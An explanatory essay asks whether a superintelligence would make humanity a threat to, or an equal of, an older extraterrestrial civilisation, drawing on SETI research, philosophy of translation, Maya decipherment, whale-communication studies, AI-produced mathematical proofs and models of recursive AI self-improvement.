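# Would superintelligence make humanity a threat to another intelligent species, or its equal?

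## What would make one intelligent species a threat to another, or its equal?

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writing on the subject is about what such a system would do to the people who built it. But if humans had one that could act on the physical world, an older and more capable technological species might see humanity as a danger, as an equal, or as not worth its attention. Nobody has detected another technological species, so every conclusion here is conditional on one existing.

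Researchers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have mostly looked at contact from the human side. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) sorted about two dozen scenarios by whether humanity would end up better off, worse off or much the same, and set aside the possible effects on the other species. They assumed a very large capability gap, a difference in what two civilisations can do, including to each other. Humans have had radio for about a century, on a planet billions of years old, so any species we met would almost certainly have had its technology for much longer. They expected humanity to lose any fight. But they added that our inferiority "may be a temporary phenomenon", and a superintelligence is the most obvious way it could end.

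### Intelligence and the ability to act

A superintelligence running on a computer in a sealed vault, with no network connection, speaker or screen, could design a starship but couldn't build any part of it. Its ability to act, meaning what an agent can change in the physical world and at what distance, would be zero. With a screen and one reader, it could do whatever that reader was willing and able to do for it. With mines, factories and launch sites, it could do far more. An agent can use its intelligence to increase its ability to act until it reaches technological maturity (the state of having every important capability that physics allows), but this takes energy, materials and time.

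Distance matters as much as strength. Humans can level a city on their own planet within the hour, but they can do almost nothing to a target 50 light years away. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) puts the Voyager 1 probe's speed at roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so it would take about half a million years to travel that far. A distant civilisation deciding whether to worry about a superintelligence on Earth would therefore care more about what the superintelligence could reach, and how soon, than about how clever it was.

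### Four relations between a weaker species and a stronger one

A weaker species can stand to a stronger one in at least four ways:

- It is negligible if nothing it does changes anything the stronger species cares about.
- It is dangerous if it can damage something the stronger species values.
- It is useful as a partner if its willing cooperation brings the stronger species something that would otherwise cost more, or that it could not get at all.
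- It is equal if it matches the stronger species in power, or if the stronger species grants it the same standing as its own kind.

Partnership has to be willing, so one species can be useful to another without being its partner. Baum and colleagues repeat a remark by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses. People use these sea lions for shows without negotiating with them.

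These relations can overlap. Two countries that trade with each other and keep large armies are each useful and dangerous to the other. Being negligible doesn't make a species safe. Baum and colleagues point out that humans have driven species to extinction without noticing that they were there, and that a much stronger civilisation could crush humanity by accident during an unrelated project. So it isn't obvious that humanity should want to stay negligible, even if the alternative is to become a danger.

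A species needs only the power to harm another to be a threat to it. A virus has no intelligence, plans or ill will, yet it can kill a human. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, the Martians defeat human armies and then die of Earth's microbes. The power to harm depends partly on where the other side is vulnerable, so a species that is far behind in nearly everything can still be dangerous if it has found one weak point. A species that is harmless today may also be able to do great harm in a thousand years, and a cautious neighbour might respond to that possibility now.

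Equality is more demanding, and it can mean equal power or equal standing. Two sides have equal power when each can do roughly the same things to the other. They have equal standing when their claims count the same under whatever rules they share. Iceland has no army and the United States has the most expensive one in the world, yet each casts one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Two armies at war can be evenly matched while neither accepts that it owes the other anything. Unlike power, standing depends on recognition, which means that the other side treats a party's claims as counting and agreements with it as binding. The other side can withhold that recognition.

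Any species that matches another in power can harm it, but many species can harm another without being nearly as powerful. If humanity's ability to act grew from a very low level, humanity would therefore become dangerous to an older civilisation before it became that civilisation's equal in power, or at the same time. The older civilisation might grant humanity equal standing at any point in this growth, even early on out of principle, or might never grant it.

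### The Fermi question and the age of light

At lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) estimates that a spreading civilisation would need one million to a hundred million years to colonise the Galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old. A single species with the means and the inclination could therefore have finished long ago. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that because there are no visitors on Earth now, which he labelled "Fact A", no other technological civilisation exists in the Galaxy. Robert Freitas objected ten years later that no contradiction follows from Fact A unless aliens would certainly send probes, the probes would still be here, and we would have noticed them.

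Searches for signals have found nothing either. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) covers more than 70,000 stars and about 100 million candidate signals, all of which turned out to be human-made. Margot concludes that fewer than one star in about 16,000, out to 20,000 light years, hosts an always-on transmitter strong enough for his search to detect. Such a transmitter would have to be effectively over two thousand times stronger than the Arecibo planetary radar, so the limit doesn't rule out weaker ones.

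Information about a distant civilisation is also out of date, because no signal travels faster than light. Light from Earth takes 50 years to reach observers 50 light years away, so in October 2026 they see the Earth of 1976. If a superintelligence came into operation here next year, they could not learn of it before 2077. Their reply, or a weapon moving at nearly the speed of light, could not arrive before about 2127, by which time the machine could have changed for a century. Superior technology can't remove this delay. The stronger side could avoid it only if it already had something stationed near Earth with the authority to act by itself.

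### Case A: an old, quiet neighbour

The rest of the argument uses two imaginary civilisations as examples. Case A is an older civilisation 50 light years away that may be thousands or millions of years ahead of us. It is quiet, meaning that it has stayed in or near its home planetary system.

A twin of Earth could quite easily be 50 light years away without our knowing. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away today's Earth could be detected with instruments that humans already have or are developing. Planetary radar, the beam that astronomers bounce off asteroids, would be detectable from 12,000 light years away, and the Deep Space Network, NASA's radio link to its spacecraft, from 65. Nitrogen dioxide from engines and power stations would be detectable only within 5.7 light years, mobile phone networks within 4, and city lights only from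 much closer than the nearest star. At 50 light years, we could therefore detect the twin only through its radar and spacecraft links. Humans point both kinds of narrow beam at objects in their own planetary system, so we would have to be in line with one of the twin's beams while listening.

The newest large survey does little to change this. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for unexplained broadband radio emission from stars within about 326 light years and found no clear excess over chance. His typical limit on steady emission is 400 million watts per hertz, a million times Earth's total leakage, which an estimate he cites puts at about 400 watts per hertz. For a star 50 light years away, closer than most of the sample, the limit is tighter by a factor of about 40 at most. A civilisation there could still emit more than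 ten thousand times as much as Earth and stay below the limit.

### Case B: an expanding civilisation far away

Case B is an expanding civilisation, one that keeps settling new star systems. It already holds many galaxies, but its border is still hundreds of millions of light years from Earth.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model of such civilisations. Its "loud" or "grabby" civilisations spread at one common speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and last until another civilisation displaces them. Hanson and colleagues fit the model to the history of life on Earth and the absence of visible alien civilisations, and estimate that each loud civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion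 years. The paper doesn't give distances to borders, but Case B fits its meeting times. If the border is 300 million light years away and both sides expand at half the speed of light, they meet in about 300 million years.

An expanding civilisation could be very large and still unseen, because a fast frontier follows close behind its own light. Ignoring the expansion of space, if a civilisation starts expanding at distance $d$ and its frontier moves at speed $v$, its first light reaches us after $d/c$ and the frontier after $d/v$, so we get $d/v - d/c$ of warning. For a start 600 million light years away, a frontier at half light speed gives 600 million years of warning, and one at nine tenths of light speed gives about 67 million.

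The same geometry produces a selection effect. Among civilisations that started at a given moment in the past, close enough for their light to have reached us by now, the share whose frontiers would also have reached us is $(v/c)^3$, where $v$ is the speed of expansion. That is one eighth at half light speed and nearly three quarters at nine tenths. On Hanson and colleagues' assumptions, no young species like ours would have arisen where a frontier had already passed. So if expansion is fast, most of the loud civilisations we might have seen would be here instead of us, and any young species that does arise should expect to see an empty sky. If expansion were slower than about a third of light speed, we should probably see huge altered regions in the sky, so their absence is evidence against loud civilisations that expand that slowly.

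### Why an old expanding civilisation is not next door

We could not simply place Case B at Case A's distance of 50 light years. A frontier moving at half the speed of light would cross that distance in a century, so to find it there and not yet here, we would have to be living in the last hundred years of an expansion that takes many millions of years. Slower ships make this coincidence only a little less unlikely. At roughly Voyager's speed the crossing takes half a million years, which is still brief for an old civilisation. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that even probes moving at about 30 kilometres a second would settle the whole Galaxy in about a billion years or less, once the motion of the stars is taken into account.

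An old, expanding civilisation 50 light years away would therefore have reached the Sun long ago, unless it had chosen to leave the Sun alone. It would also have had to hide its activity around all the neighbouring stars. Baum and colleagues list some ways to hide, from lurking among the asteroids to surrounding Earth with a virtual planetarium that shows an empty universe. The civilisation might hide for scientific reasons, keeping Earth as a kind of nature reserve, or out of fear, as in the Dark Forest argument, which holds that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects because it can't know the other's intentions or future power.

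This inference has some weaknesses. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues showed that if settlements die out after a while, the Galaxy can end up with lasting clusters of settled stars surrounded by large empty regions. In one of their simulations, a typical star had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without a settlement. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) suggests that expanding civilisations would prefer small stars, which burn for far longer than the Sun, and might pass the Sun by. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without the conspicuous changes that Hanson and colleagues assume, so an empty sky is evidence only against conspicuous expansion.

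All three describe civilisations that leave gaps or leave few traces. None of them explains why we wouldn't see a civilisation that fills every region it reaches, changes how those regions look and never dies out. If such a civilisation exists, it is far away, and the light now reaching us from the regions it occupies left before the civilisation arrived there.

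## Can a less advanced civilisation understand a more advanced one?

Suppose astronomers detect a radio message from Case A, the old and quiet neighbour 50 light years away. Whether that neighbour treats humanity as a danger or an equal depends partly on what each side can learn about the other. Two parties can't strike a bargain if neither can tell what the other is offering, and a species that can't predict its neighbour's actions has one more reason to fear it.

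### Decoding, predicting and grasping

Decoding a message means recovering what its sender meant. This requires a large amount of text and something that connects the text to the world, such as a translation into a known language or a chance to watch the speakers use their words. A decoding can be tested on new passages, since a wrong one will soon produce nonsense.

A civilisation can predict another's behaviour without sharing a language, but it needs a record of what the other has done in different circumstances, and its forecasts have to come true. Babylonian astronomers used long records to predict lunar eclipses without any idea of gravity. An amateur playing a strong chess program can predict that she will lose, but not the program's next move. So a weaker mind that knows what a stronger one is trying to achieve can sometimes predict the result without knowing the steps.

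Someone who understands a scientific theory can use it without help. They can work out results that nobody has given them, fix a device that depends on the theory, and say where it stops being accurate. People can own a device without understanding the science behind it; most people who carry a phone, for example, could not make a transistor.

A civilisation could have any one of these abilities and lack the others. Philosophers who disagree about whether we could understand a superior mind often mean different abilities by "understand".

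### Reasons to expect a barrier

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine asked how a linguist could translate a language with no known relatives and no interpreters, a task he called radical translation. He imagined a rabbit running past and a speaker saying "gavagai", which the linguist writes down as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, still attached to one another, and a brief stage of a rabbit's life, so pointing at the animal can't settle which of these the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate "same", and a suitably odd translation of "same" will make an odd reading of "gavagai" fit the answers. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict.

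This matters less for cooperation than it might seem to. If both manuals fit all the behaviour, they give the same forecasts, and a trader who thinks "gavagai" means attached rabbit parts will still get a rabbit. A bigger problem for a radio message is that the sender and receiver don't share surroundings. Quine's linguist stands beside the speaker, sees the same rabbit, and can say "Gavagai?" when the next animal runs past and watch for a yes. At 50 light years, each such question takes a century. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) starts from this lack of shared context and warns that contact could end in mutual destruction.

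Nicholas Rescher thought the difficulty went beyond language. In his essay *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985), he argued that a science depends on the inquirers as well as on nature. A species with different senses, needs and surroundings might use different mathematics, study different parts of nature, and apply different concepts even to the parts we both study. It would then be a mistake to assume that its science was a later stage of ours. For example, a species that evolved in an ocean under a shell of ice might understand pressure and currents well long before it discovered stars.

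A species that sends radio messages must agree with us about what an antenna does, whatever concepts it uses. Human physicists have two versions of mechanics that look nothing alike. Newton's has forces that push on bodies, while Lagrange's has a single quantity, the action, which doesn't change to first order when a body's path changes slightly. Both give the same orbits, and students learn to turn one into the other. So where aliens have different concepts for things we also study, I expect we could eventually learn them, though it would take a long time. Rescher's argument is stronger for subjects that humans have never had a reason to take up, because we would have no version of our own to start from.

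Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some things may be permanently beyond human understanding. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Rats are closed to some things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to some that humans can, such as the electron. McGinn saw no reason to think humans were free of such limits, and he suggested that we cannot understand the link between brain and consciousness. If he is right, an older species might have whole sciences that we could not learn even if it tried to teach us.

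The comparison with animals is good evidence that some minds can't understand some things. It's weaker evidence that any particular thing is beyond human understanding, because humans, unlike rats, can write down partial results for others to improve. The long failure to explain consciousness doesn't settle whether humans can explain it, since a problem they will solve in 300 years looks the same today as one they can never solve.

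### Reasons to doubt it

Donald Davidson argued against the idea of a language that nobody else could ever translate. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he pointed out that an interpreter has to work out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time. She can start only by assuming that they are mostly right about the things around them. For example, if they say a certain sentence whenever it rains, it's probably about rain. If no assumption of this kind ever worked, she would have no grounds for thinking that they believed or meant anything, and so no reason to call their noises a language.

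Davidson argued against the idea of a language that could never be translated, so his argument has little bearing on one that people have merely failed to translate so far. Scholars were sure that Maya inscriptions were writing long before they could read them. Davidson's argument also concerns what we would have reason to believe rather than what exists. Thomas Nagel made this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), using the example of a community of people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that no thoughts lie beyond their understanding, but he would be wrong, because other people understand general relativity. An alien starship in orbit would be good evidence of intelligence even if nobody could interpret anything its crew said.

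Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that every mind has to economise because all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A mind that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, and so could never learn from experience. For this reason, Minsky expected any intelligence to have symbols for objects, causes and goals.

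Minsky's other argument came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote down the simplest possible computer programs one after another, using the abstract machines Alan Turing described in 1936. Among the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. A mind that searches among simple processes should therefore find counting early, and find anything similar but different only much later. Even a small change to arithmetic would also make it useless for keeping track of real objects. If 139 and 145 were the same number, for example, then 6 would be zero and 4 plus 5 would be 3.

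The experiment supports the idea of a shared arithmetic. Minsky argued mostly by analogy that we would also share ideas of goals and trade, and he called his own arguments "very weak". He also assumed that the aliens would want to cooperate. He conceded that communication might be infeasible with minds that have evolved far beyond ours, although they might still keep accounts of space and time that we could follow. In Case A the neighbour may be millions of years ahead, the situation he was least confident about. Still, a simple agreement about who may use which star requires little more than quantities, places and dates.

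In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch claimed that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares minds to computers. An adding machine can do only a few jobs, but once a machine can run any program, a better machine differs from it only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds made the same jump when they became able to create new explanations, and that people can make up for slowness and poor memory with paper, computers and time. On this view, monkeys have not made the jump, and there is no further jump that would put a more advanced mind beyond human understanding.

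McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether minds come in many grades or there is one threshold that humans have passed. Nobody has proved that explaining is universal in the way computing is. But even if Deutsch is right, humans might not have enough time to understand a more advanced civilisation's ideas. Suppose an expert can absorb five pages of a hard proof a day. A proof of 1,147 pages, the length of one that an AI system produced in 2026, would take her about eight months. A proof a thousand times longer would take more than 600 years. She could share the work with colleagues, but then no single person would understand the whole proof.

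### Greek books and Maya glyphs

Humans have tried to learn from civilisations that could not answer. In the 1980s, SETI researchers at NASA often compared a one-way message from space with the Greek learning that western Europe recovered in the Middle Ages. Ben Finney, an anthropologist who had worked with them, thought the comparison too optimistic. He and the historian Jerry Bentley contrasted it with a harder case in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015).

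Classical Greek texts always had some readers. After the fall of the western Roman Empire, few people in western Europe could read Greek, but Byzantine scholars went on studying the texts and writing commentaries on them. Muslim scholars translated Aristotle and Plato into Arabic, and translators in Spain and Sicily, many of them Jewish, then translated the Arabic versions into Latin and Castilian. If a text had suffered from being translated twice, a reader with money could commission a new translation directly from the Greek, as Thomas Aquinas did for Aristotle. At each step somebody knew both languages, and everyone involved was human and had much the same culture.

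The Maya carved and painted their hieroglyphs in southern Mexico and Central America, mostly between about AD 250 and 900. Spanish priests later destroyed most Maya books. When European and American explorers came upon the abandoned cities in the 1820s to 1840s, none of them could read the inscriptions, and scholars were still struggling to read them more than a century later.

Scholars deciphered Maya mathematics first, as SETI researchers would expect. They worked out that a dot meant one and a bar meant five, that the Maya counted in twenties and had a sign for zero, and that their calendars followed the Sun, the Moon and Venus. Finney and Bentley argue that this success delayed the decipherment of the other glyphs, because it strengthened a belief that each glyph stood for an idea and did not represent speech. A carved altar at the city of Copan shows the 16 kings of the city's dynasty,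 but some scholars thought it recorded an astronomy congress. In 1950 Eric Thompson, the leading authority of the day, still maintained that all glyphs except those for numbers and the calendar expressed mystical concepts, and his influence held back other approaches for decades.

In 1952 the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov showed how Maya glyphs could be read. He treated them as signs for syllables and small units of meaning in a spoken language, then used surviving Mayan languages, which most of the three million living Maya still speak, to work out what they meant. His approach also explained a list of signs collected in the 16th century by the Spanish bishop Diego de Landa, which had produced mostly nonsense when read as an alphabet. Landa had asked Maya informants for the sign for each letter of the Spanish alphabet. They had no letters, so they seem to have given him signs that sounded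 like the Spanish names of the letters. Most of the inscriptions turned out to be about kings and wars.

More than 10,000 funeral inscriptions survive in Etruscan, a language spoken in Italy before the Romans. Scholars can read them aloud because the alphabet is similar to early Greek. But they have no long parallel text in a known language and no descendant of Etruscan to consult, and the Mayanist Michael Coe concluded that nobody had translated it. He thought that nobody ever translates a script without knowing the language behind it.

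A radio message from Case A would come with no descendant language, parallel text or native speaker, and with nothing like the temples, tombs and portraits that helped scholars work out what a Maya inscription was about.

### A message meant for strangers

Aliens who wanted us to understand them could design a message for the purpose, unlike Maya scribes, who weren't writing for people on other continents. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, an artificial language that begins with arithmetic and builds up to time, behaviour and social life. Others have proposed starting with the chemical elements and the boiling points of pure substances. When Finney presented the Maya case at a congress in Jerusalem in 1994, people in the audience lectured him on prime numbers. The astronomer Jean Heidmann said that aliens only needed to transmit their encyclopedia, and that computers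 could do the rest.

I think the objection is good but limited. A designed message would remove much of the difficulty with numbers and physics, as Finney and Bentley granted. They doubted the next step, from physical constants to history, politics and intentions, which are the subjects a frightened neighbour would most need to understand.

The astronomer René Heller published a mock alien message for people to solve. Smithsonian Magazine reported that solvers helped one another over the internet, and that those closest to Heller in culture and education were more likely to succeed. This is discouraging for the idea of a universal code, because every solver was already a human who had studied mathematics at school, like Heller.

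Douglas Vakoch, who has long worked on the design of interstellar messages, suggests in Cato Unbound's *The Importance of Active SETI* that it may be easier for the more advanced civilisation to decode the less advanced one. An older civilisation has probably met others before and has practice, though it might not realise that humans depend heavily on sight, or how elementary our science is compared with its own. He concludes that humans should send messages as well as listen. He also cites an estimate that, if our radio telescopes keep growing as they have since the 1930s, they could detect television signals like Earth's from 500 light years away within three centuries.

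A neighbour at 50 light years with such telescopes could have received decades of our television programmes. Television pairs words with pictures of what they describe, so it would supply some of the shared scenes that Quine's linguist relied on. The stronger civilisation might therefore understand human speech long before humans could understand any of its language. But the newest programmes would be 50 years old, so they would be little help in predicting what people would do with a superintelligence.

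### What researchers have learned from whales and dolphins

Humans have no parallel text or related language to help them understand whales and dolphins, just as they would have none for a radio message from another civilisation. But they can follow the animals, record them for years and see what they do, which they could not do with the senders of the message.

Machine analysis has found a good deal of structure in whale communication. *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (Inbal Arnon, Simon Kirby and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight years of humpback recordings, dividing the songs wherever one sound was a poor guide to the next, a cue that human babies use to find words in speech. A few of the resulting pieces were very common and most were rare, in roughly the same proportions as words in human languages. *WhAM* (Orr Paradise and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained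 on about 10,000 recordings of codas, the short click patterns that sperm whales exchange. The model generates new codas from any sound prompt, and its internal representations help identify a coda's rhythm and the social group it came from.

Neither result is a translation. A model can learn which click tends to follow which without any information about what the clicks are for, and the humpback researchers warned that their statistics didn't show that the songs carry meaning. Centauri Dreams' *The Language of Contact* (2026) describes a similar problem with human signs. Christian Bentz and colleagues studied several thousand geometric signs that hunter-gatherers in central Europe engraved about 40,000 years ago, and found that the sequences were as complex as proto-cuneiform, an early script from around 3000 BC. That complexity is a measure of how much the signs could have recorded, but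 not of what any of them meant.

Researchers have come closer to understanding animal sounds where they could connect a sound with an event. Laela Sayigh and colleagues (2025) identified 22 types of whistle shared by several wild bottlenose dolphins near Sarasota, Florida. They played some of these back to the dolphins and watched their reactions. One type seems to be an alarm, since dolphins often moved away, and another may be a kind of question about something unexpected. These readings of two whistle types are still tentative after some 40 years of fieldwork with a fellow mammal. Better software would help with a message from Case A, but it couldn't replace playing signals back to the senders and watching how they react.

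Watching a more advanced civilisation can also mislead. During and after the Second World War, people on some Pacific islands saw aircraft bring in huge quantities of goods, and some of them built imitation airstrips in the hope that more would come. They were right that planes land where there are airstrips, but they couldn't see the factories, shipping and war that explained the planes. In *Cargo Cults and the Ethics of Active SETI* (2018), the anthropologist John Traphagan uses these movements, which outsiders named cargo cults, to think about contact with an advanced civilisation. He treats them as something that islanders, colonial officials, soldiers and anthropologists built up together as each group, including the more powerful ones, formed theories about the others. He recommends that humans refrain from sending messages to other civilisations for now.

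Humans watching an older species would risk relying on a rule that fits everything they have seen so far, but for the wrong reasons. The rule would predict the species' behaviour well until conditions changed, and then fail without warning.

### If a superintelligence understood on our behalf

A superintelligence might decode an alien message for humans, since it could compare far more possible readings than any team of scholars. If it had learned from human writing, it might also explain the message in terms we understand, much as Arabic and Byzantine scholars explained Aristotle to later readers. It would still be limited by the evidence in the message. If two translations fitted everything received, it could list both but would need a reply from the sender to choose between them.

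Humans could share a superintelligence's understanding of a decoded alien message, just as a president who speaks no Mandarin can understand a Chinese proposal through a good interpreter. They could also use its forecasts without following the reasoning, as people do with weather forecasts. Scientific understanding is harder to pass on. If a superintelligence mastered alien physics and built a working engine from it, humans could have the engine without understanding the physics, unless the machine could also teach them. If they couldn't check what it told them, they would have to take its word for it.

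A weaker mind can sometimes check an answer it could not have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is the answer. Similarly, mathematicians can write a proof in a programming language called Lean and have a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check requires no insight into the subject, and people who trust the program can accept the theorem without following the argument.

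In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of such material from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* includes Lean versions of many of the proofs and says that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

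Some specialists could not follow the AI-generated results that OpenAI released in their own fields. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A week before the release, AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, wrote in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians are by custom expected to understand the arguments in their papers and to have checked them themselves, but that AI can now produce arguments that the person who asked for them can neither understand nor verify. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reported that the group later called the release the beginning, not the completion, of human understanding of the work.

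Readers who could not follow a proof could rely on Lean to check it only if OpenAI had written a Lean version. According to Infobae, about 42 per cent of the main results have one. For the rest, people have to rely on human referees or on the model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, among the proofs without Lean versions.

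When Lean checks a proof, it confirms that a formal statement follows from formal definitions, but a person still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the written paper with the Lean proof and found that the two didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But Lean had not checked the argument in the paper, so readers could not rely on the Lean check to show that the paper was correct.

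A weaker mind can verify a result without grasping why it is true, if it understands the claim and can trust the checker. This works best in mathematics, where the claim is often much shorter than the proof. Humans could partly verify alien science by experiment. They could test an engine without understanding how it works, although they would learn little about how it behaves in conditions they hadn't tried.

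Humans could also test a superintelligence's translation of an alien message. They could hold back half of the message, have the machine translate the rest, and see whether the vocabulary and grammar it worked out also made sense of the missing half. Several systems could translate the message separately. If they all agreed that the neighbour was promising to leave the Sun alone, humans would have good reason to believe that the message said so. They would have no comparable way to check that the neighbour meant it, and a breach that began at the neighbour's home would take 50 years to show up in human telescopes.

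## How far could superintelligence close the gap in power, and how fast?

A civilisation can discover each law of physics only once. After a million years of research, Case A may have nothing important left to find, and a newcomer with a superintelligence might then catch up with it. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over research from people, including research on AI.
2. Research speeds up, because machines can work without rest and in very large numbers.
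3. Human technology approaches the limits that physics sets.
4. The older civilisation reached those limits long ago and could go no further, so its lead in technology shrinks towards zero.

If technology has an upper limit, a civilisation that starts late can still draw level with one that reached the limit long ago. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a reason to think that such a limit exists. According to his Technological Completion Conjecture, a civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless it effectively stops doing science. It would then have reached technological maturity. The order of its inventions would affect when it got each capability, but not which ones it ended up with. If it neglected some line of research, better instruments would later make that research so easy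 that a tiny effort would succeed.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so. A civilisation might also stop its research before completing it. If Case A did that half a million years ago, a newcomer could overtake it.

The conjecture covers general capabilities, such as making a material or reaching a certain speed, but not facts about particular places. The older species in Case A may have watched the nearby stars for a million years and met other species. A superintelligence on Earth couldn't work out that history from the laws of physics, so the older species would still know more about the region even if its lead in technology disappeared.

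### Where AI stands in October 2026

No superintelligence exists yet, and expectations about the steps towards one differ by decades. OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher (*Research acceleration*, September 2026), though this is a company's goal, not an independent forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Those dates assume that most of the expert panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert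 thought 80 per cent likely. To meet the definition, a system must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a superintelligence would have to do better than that.

### Does AI research feed itself yet?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this might not happen, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

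They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. Better AI finds more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

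Here $r$ is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1. The term $k$ is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, and estimate $k$ at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The term $e$ is the percentage increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The product of the three is greater than 1 only if $e$ is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

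Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' claim is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably lower and the loop further from sustaining itself. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the benefit of each point to be growing, so the latest points may be worth more than the average.

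Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might run for only a short time. Software that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can be made at most twice as fast. AI might also improve quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, but more slowly elsewhere. Computing power and data could run short, and political opposition could slow progress. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

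These obstacles matter a great deal to people planning for the 2030s, but less to the comparison with Case A. If human technology took another 10,000 years to mature, that would be only 1 per cent of a million-year lead, so humanity could eventually catch up without any superintelligence. A superintelligence might compress the change into less than a century, the time Case A would need to see it begin and get any response here. That would make it a technological explosion, a rise so fast that the weaker side overtakes the stronger before the stronger can respond.

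### From designs to industry in space

Even if a superintelligence worked out all of physics in a year, humanity would need far more energy and machinery than it has now to match an older civilisation's power.

Humans use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much, so human energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. That would take around 1,500 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or 44 years if energy use doubled every year. After the first 13 doublings, human energy use would equal all the sunlight that falls on Earth. The waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable before then, so most of the growth would have to happen in space.

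Thinking faster does little to shorten some of the delays. The BepiColombo spacecraft left Earth in October 2018 and is due to enter orbit around Mercury in November 2026. To find out whether a new alloy survives ten years of radiation, engineers can simulate the damage or use a stronger source, but they can't be sure they have allowed for everything until some of the alloy has been exposed for ten years. A superintelligence could get by with fewer tests and run many of them at once, but it would still have to wait for the results.

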